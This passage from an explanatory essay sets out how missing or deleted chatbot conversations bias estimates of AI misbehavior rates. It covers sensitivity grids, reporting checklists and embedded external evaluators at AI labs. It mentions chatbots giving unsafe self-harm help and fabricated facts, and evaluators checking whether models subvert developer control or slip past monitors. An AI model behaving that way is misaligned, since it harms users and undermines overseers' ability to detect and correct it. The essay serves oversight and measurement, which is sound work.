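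Studies of companion chatbots are much smaller. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 553 transcripts that people donated from Replika and Character.AI to study how these services respond to vulnerable users. They combined the donated transcripts with 386 from a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks.

| Source | Who is absent | Does it include deleted chats? |
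|---|---|---|
| Rutgers panel | People outside the US, under-18s, users of other chatbots and anyone unwilling to share | The project's home page does not say |
| Donated companion chats | Anyone who didn't want to donate, and any conversation a donor held back | Probably not, since people donate what they still have |
| Four-week study | Anyone who didn't join, and later weeks for anyone who quit | Probably, if the researchers recorded the chats themselves |

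Donors to the companion study chose which conversations to share, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the collection. Like users who delete conversations, donors made their choice after seeing the model's answers. Someone might withhold an embarrassing conversation, or donate their worst one because they want researchers to see it. The direction of the bias could therefore differ between kinds of harm.

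The researchers then cut the 553 donated transcripts to 145 by excluding role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and conversations too short to be meaningful. These exclusions removed 80% of the Character.AI transcripts (496 became 98) and 18% of the Replika transcripts (57 became 47). They make sense for a study of how chatbots respond to people's real troubles, but would be a serious problem for estimating a misbehavior rate. A chatbot can also do harm in role-play, and someone who gets an awful first answer may leave at once, producing a very short transcript.

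A few people can also dominate such a collection. The 47 Replika conversations contain about 26,000 of the study's 47,000 turns, mostly because a few are extremely long. Their mean length is 564 turns, but the median is 30. A rate per turn would largely describe those few users, so Chu and colleagues analyze Replika by conversation instead.

The Rutgers panel doesn't have this weakness. A company could compare the mix of subjects in its filtered logs with the mix in the panel to see whether its filters had removed too many conversations about a subject such as emotional support. It would need to use the same definitions, because they make a large difference. Rutgers found that 10.2% of conversations were mainly about health, but that 22% were about health when a classifier read every conversation and counted emotional support. For the panel's list of subjects, a language model read only the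 person's side of each conversation, so those figures can't show how often ChatGPT answered badly.

In the panel's conversations about politics, users asked ChatGPT for evidence only 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. People who don't check an answer are unlikely to delete it for being false, so k for fabricated facts may be close to 1. This is only a hint, because someone can check a claim elsewhere and delete the conversation without mentioning it to ChatGPT. It also doesn't apply to harms that are obvious to the user, such as cruel or frightening answers.

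A panel like this could measure k without an AI company's help if it recorded conversations as they took place. The researchers could check which ones later disappeared from each person's ChatGPT history, then grade the deleted and surviving conversations in the same way. If people deleted 5% of their chats (an invented figure), Rutgers University would have 170,000 deleted conversations. Suppose the researchers graded one reply in each for unsafe help with self-harm, and the rate among surviving chats matched OpenAI's 3.7 per 100,000. They would expect about six cases among the deleted chats if k were 1 and about 31 if k were 5, a large enough difference to tell the two values apart. The panelists would have to agree to this use of their deleted chats, but researchers could ask them when they joined, before they had any chats they wanted to hide.

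## Comparing two models and reporting the result

A company deciding whether to replace one model with another has an observed rate, a missing share and an unknown value of k for each model. In an invented example, the company gives the new model to a random half of its accounts for two weeks before deciding, and leaves the other half on the old one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| All conversations | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
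| Available for grading | 9,000,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Missing share (m) | 10% | 25% |
| Random sample graded | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful conversations found | 120 | 90 |
| Observed rate per 100,000 | 12 | 9 |

The new model's observed rate is a quarter lower, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.038). But 25% of its conversations are missing, compared with 10% for the old model. The company assigned accounts at random, so the two groups of users were alike at the start, and something about the new model or the way the company logs it must have caused the extra missing conversations.

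### Where the advantage disappears

Each model gets its own k in the formula for the true rate:

old model: 12 × (0.90 + 0.10 × k for the old model)

new model: 9 × (0.75 + 0.25 × k for the new model)

If the old model's missing conversations are harmful as often as its graded ones, its true rate is 12 per 100,000. The new model's rate reaches 12 per 100,000 when its k is 2.33. At that value, 525 of the new model's 1,200 harmful conversations (44%) would be missing and 675 would be available.

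If the old model's k is 3, its true rate is 14.4, and the new model loses its advantage when its own k reaches 3.4. If both models have the same k, the tipping point is about 3.9. A shared k raises the new model's rate more because more of its conversations are missing.

Assuming the same k for both models implies that users treated them differently. At k = 3.9, about 30% of the old model's harmful conversations would be missing, compared with 56% of the new model's. Whether that difference is believable depends on why more of the new model's conversations disappeared. A storage fault might have erased a sixth of the new model's conversations that users had not deleted, regardless of content. If users had deleted the same share of harmful conversations under both models, the new model would then still be a quarter better, whatever that share was. But if users deleted the extra conversations,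 they may have done so because of the model's answers.

### Statistical significance goes first

The claim that the new model is significantly better at the 5% level fails much earlier, once the new model's k reaches about 1.06 with the old model's k at 1. If the new model's 2,500,000 missing conversations were harmful at the same rate as its graded ones, 225 of them would be harmful. Another 14 would be enough to make the difference no longer significant.

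The result is this fragile because it was only just significant to begin with. The 95% interval for the new model's advantage runs from 0.2 to 5.8 per 100,000 before any allowance for missing data. Grading ten times as many conversations would raise the tipping point for significance to about 1.9 if the observed rates stayed the same, still short of the 2.33 at which the advantage itself is gone. (These figures treat conversations as independent. If a few accounts produced many of the harmful ones, the result might not be significant even with nothing missing.)

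### Reading the grid

For trials with two groups, the National Research Council recommends choosing a separate assumption about the missing outcomes in each group, testing the difference, and repeating this over all plausible pairs of assumptions. The table applies this method to the two models. Each cell gives the new model's true rate minus the old model's, per 100,000, so a negative number means the new model misbehaves less often. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

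| | New k = 1 | New k = 2 | New k = 3 | New k = 4 | New k = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Old k = 1** | −3.0* | −0.8 | +1.5 | +3.8 | +6.0* |
| **Old k = 2** | −4.2* | −2.0 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +4.8* |
| **Old k = 3** | −5.4* | −3.2 | −0.9 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| **Old k = 4** | −6.6* | −4.4* | −2.1 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| **Old k = 5** | −7.8* | −5.6* | −3.3 | −1.1 | +1.2 |

The top left cell shows the usual analysis, which assumes nothing is wrong with the missing conversations. The assumed behavior in the new model's missing conversations gets worse from left to right, and in the old model's from top to bottom. The tipping points are where the difference between the models changes sign.

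If a cell has a negative number and an asterisk, the company can switch everyone to the new model and say that it does less harm. A negative number without an asterisk supports a weaker claim. With both k values at 2, for instance, the new model's rate could be anywhere from 5.3 lower to 1.4 higher. If the company had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 2 per 100,000 in return for a more capable model, it could still switch but couldn't advertise the new model as safer.

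Where the number is positive without an asterisk, the new model looks worse, but chance could explain the gap, so the company would need better evidence before switching. In the two cells with a positive number and an asterisk, the company should keep the old model until it has fixed the new one.

Some pairs are much more plausible than others, so the company shouldn't simply count cells. The National Research Council advises giving little weight to analyses that rest on extreme assumptions, and a lot of weight to those that are about as plausible as the main analysis. The grid may also need values of k below 1, since people sometimes delete good answers for privacy. If the old model's k were 0.5, the new model's tipping point would fall from 2.33 to about 2.1.

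Suppose the company had decided before grading that k could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3 for each model. That range covers the nine cells at the top left. Seven favor the new model, but only three of those do so significantly, and two favor the old one. The most worrying cell has the old model's k at 1 and the new model's at 3. Something made many more of the new model's conversations disappear, so it is more plausible than usual that similar people reacted this differently to the two models. The company can't yet claim that the new model does less harm.

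### What the report should contain

A reader can check this reasoning only if the company publishes its inputs. Seven items are enough. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

| Item | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of consumer conversations in which a fixed grader finds dangerous medical advice, over two weeks, up to the point at which a user leaves |
| Flow account | 10,000,000 conversations per model, with the number left after each step |
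| Missing share by cause | Deleted: 4% for the old model, 19% for the new. Withheld from analysts: 5% for both. Unreadable: 1% for both |
| Main assumption | Missing conversations are like graded ones (k = 1 for both models) |
| Range for k, fixed in advance | 1 to 3 for each model. Violations were about twice as common in conversations where the user's mood had soured, and deleted chats could be worse than those |
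| Tipping point | The new model's k is 2.33 if the old model's is 1, and 3.4 if it is 3. Significance is lost at 1.06 |
| Action if the tipping point is inside the range | Make no claim of lower harm. Keep half the accounts on each model and grade random samples of deleted chats from both |

Breaking down the missing share by cause is particularly useful here because deletions account for the whole increase. If only the new model's deleted chats are worse than its graded ones, the tipping point is a k of about 2.8. A random sample of 100,000 of those deleted chats would contain about 9 harmful ones if k were 1 and about 25 if k were 2.8, so the company could probably tell the two cases apart.

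The last row commits the company to a specific action. Without it, a company that found its tipping point inside the range could decide afterward that the range had been too cautious. The report should also state the harm that waiting could cause. If the new model really does produce 3 fewer harmful conversations per 100,000, staying on the old one means about 300 more harmful conversations in every 10,000,000.

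The company should report the tipping point alongside the share of harmful conversations that would have to be missing, which is 44% here. If the total number of conversations is commercially sensitive, the company can publish percentages for each step instead, because the calculation doesn't require the total.

### Committing in advance

A company might object that it can't write down its assumptions before it has seen any data, because its products and software change too quickly. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study shows that this is feasible. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers file dated plans. They listed the kinds of misbehavior they would count, the measurement window, the scoring rule, the statistical tests and three hypotheses:

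- The simulation would predict rates better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.
- It would predict them better than OpenAI's older tests on difficult prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more.

The team filed its plan on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic, which changed the predictions, and filed an update on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until April 21. The team then found two mistakes in its comparison figures, and correcting them made the simulation look less impressive. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

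| Version | Better than "no change"? (p-value) | Better than difficult prompts? (p-value) |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The result of the second comparison went from unconvincing to strong to borderline across successive versions. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, since they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. Because they dated and published each version, readers can see how much the changes mattered. Anyone who saw only the April figures would have been far too confident. The April update is also weaker evidence than a forecast made entirely before release, because by April people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks and the team could have picked up hints about its behavior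 in other ways.

The third hypothesis is the best precedent for stating a range of k, because it also depended on assumptions the team couldn't fully check. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They wrote down both assumptions beforehand and committed to dropping the claim if the audit confirmed a new kind with at least ten cases. They could have added "we consider k above 3 implausible for deleted chats, for these reasons" in another line or two, but the registration contains no such range. It therefore keeps the forecasts from being changed in hindsight but doesn't address missing conversations.

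Publishing a plan early could help people who want to distort the results. In its appendix on the Insights pilot, Anthropic says it publishes the sampling window only after a study, so that outsiders don't know when to plant conversations. The same secrecy would make it harder for someone planning a fraud to avoid the sample. A company could file a sealed, dated plan with a third party and open it once the window has closed.

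### What laboratories have published

No published safety estimate discussed here contains all seven items. OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 comes closest to fully reporting a misbehavior rate, but Anthropic's pilot reports more about what was withheld.

| Item | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rates | Anthropic's Insights pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Behaviors, grader, window and eligible traffic, but no rule for users who quit | Research questions, products, customer types and the months sampled |
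| Flow account | List of exclusions and the sample size | List of exclusions and sample sizes |
| Missing share by cause | Not given | Given for the final review by staff |
| Main assumption | Rates best represent the filtered traffic | Not a misbehavior estimate |
| Range for k, tipping point and action | Not given | Not a misbehavior estimate |

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing many rates that reflect badly on its models and for checking its forecasts against what happened. The missing pieces are mostly arithmetic that OpenAI could do itself, since it presumably knows, at least roughly, how many conversations each filter removed.

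Anthropic's pilot had a different purpose, so its lack of a tipping point shouldn't count against it. It excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and included coding conversations only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data. For METR, the pilot used a window spanning a model release so that the researchers could compare usage before and after. A safety team could compare misbehavior in the same way, but it would need the share of records missing in each period, and the pilot gives only one figure for the whole study.

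Documents about risks inside the companies disclose other information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the number of coding tasks that OpenAI reran and flagged, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discloses a gap in its monitoring of contractors' conversations. Few companies would volunteer such a gap, but a flow account should include it.

For Google and Meta, the closest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report does not estimate a misbehavior rate in production traffic, but it states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can use this statement much as they would use a tipping point for missing conversations, to judge whether the hidden part could change the answer. Companies could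 put a similar sentence at the top of a safety estimate, as long as they also published the calculation behind it.

### Who could verify the counts

Readers have to trust the company's numbers unless an outside auditor checks them. The auditor could check most of a flow account without reading any private conversations. They could compare the company's count of conversations with an independent record, such as server logs or bills. They could also open test accounts, hold 1,000 conversations, delete some, make others temporary, and ask the company to show where each one ended up. If a fault were losing 1% of all conversations at random, the auditor would almost certainly find it this way. If it were losing one in 1,000, there would be about a 37% chance that none of the test conversations was lost and the auditor missed the fault.

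It is harder to find traffic that the company has left out of the account, as Anthropic had with its contractors' traffic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that risk depends on a company's procedures as much as on its models, for example on whether its monitors cover all deployments. Someone working inside the company might be able to find that out, but an outsider who only tests the finished model can't.

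Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let such people in. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

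OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own assignment:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
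- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

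OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of the promise.

For the problem of missing chats, the subject of the assessments matters more than the level of access. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so none of the four assignments covers how many ChatGPT conversations users have deleted. Apollo's assignment comes closest, because one of the claims Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and it can't establish that without knowing which internal runs left no usable log.

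The publication rules could also keep readers of a safety estimate from seeing the information they most need. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told an assessor that the team had chosen its range for k after seeing the results. Without OpenAI's confirmation, the assessor would need other proof, such as a dated draft. A public registration would show whether the team had chosen the range beforehand, and the assessor could cite it without anyone's permission.

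Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions, and to say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. An assessor with the same right could write that a company had declined to disclose what share of its records was missing, and that readers therefore could not interpret the published rate.

Outsiders can learn from private versions of a report, as METR's earlier work shows. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

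In a later, less reassuring case, Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it didn't show readers how close the estimate was to two. "Below our limit" has the same defect when a company doesn't publish the tipping point.

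Another concern is that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from the inside, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A flow account would be sensible to include in the first standard, since checking it takes little AI expertise and exposes little private text.

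### Warning signs

A reader of a safety report can spot many problems without access to any logs:

- The report gives a rate and a sample size, but not the number or share of conversations that never had a chance of being in the sample.
- The observed rate fell from one model to the next while the missing share rose, or the report gives the missing share for only one of them.
- The company answers a question about deleted chats by pointing out how many conversations it graded.
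- The list of exclusions has no percentages, or the report calls the sample "representative" without saying of what.
- The company applies one value of k to every kind of loss and every kind of misbehavior.
- The range for k has no date, or its upper end falls just short of the tipping point.
- The report gives the tipping point at which the new model stops looking better, but claims a statistically significant improvement, which would disappear much sooner.
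- No conversation is listed as ungraded, which probably means that the company counted grader failures as harmless or dropped them.
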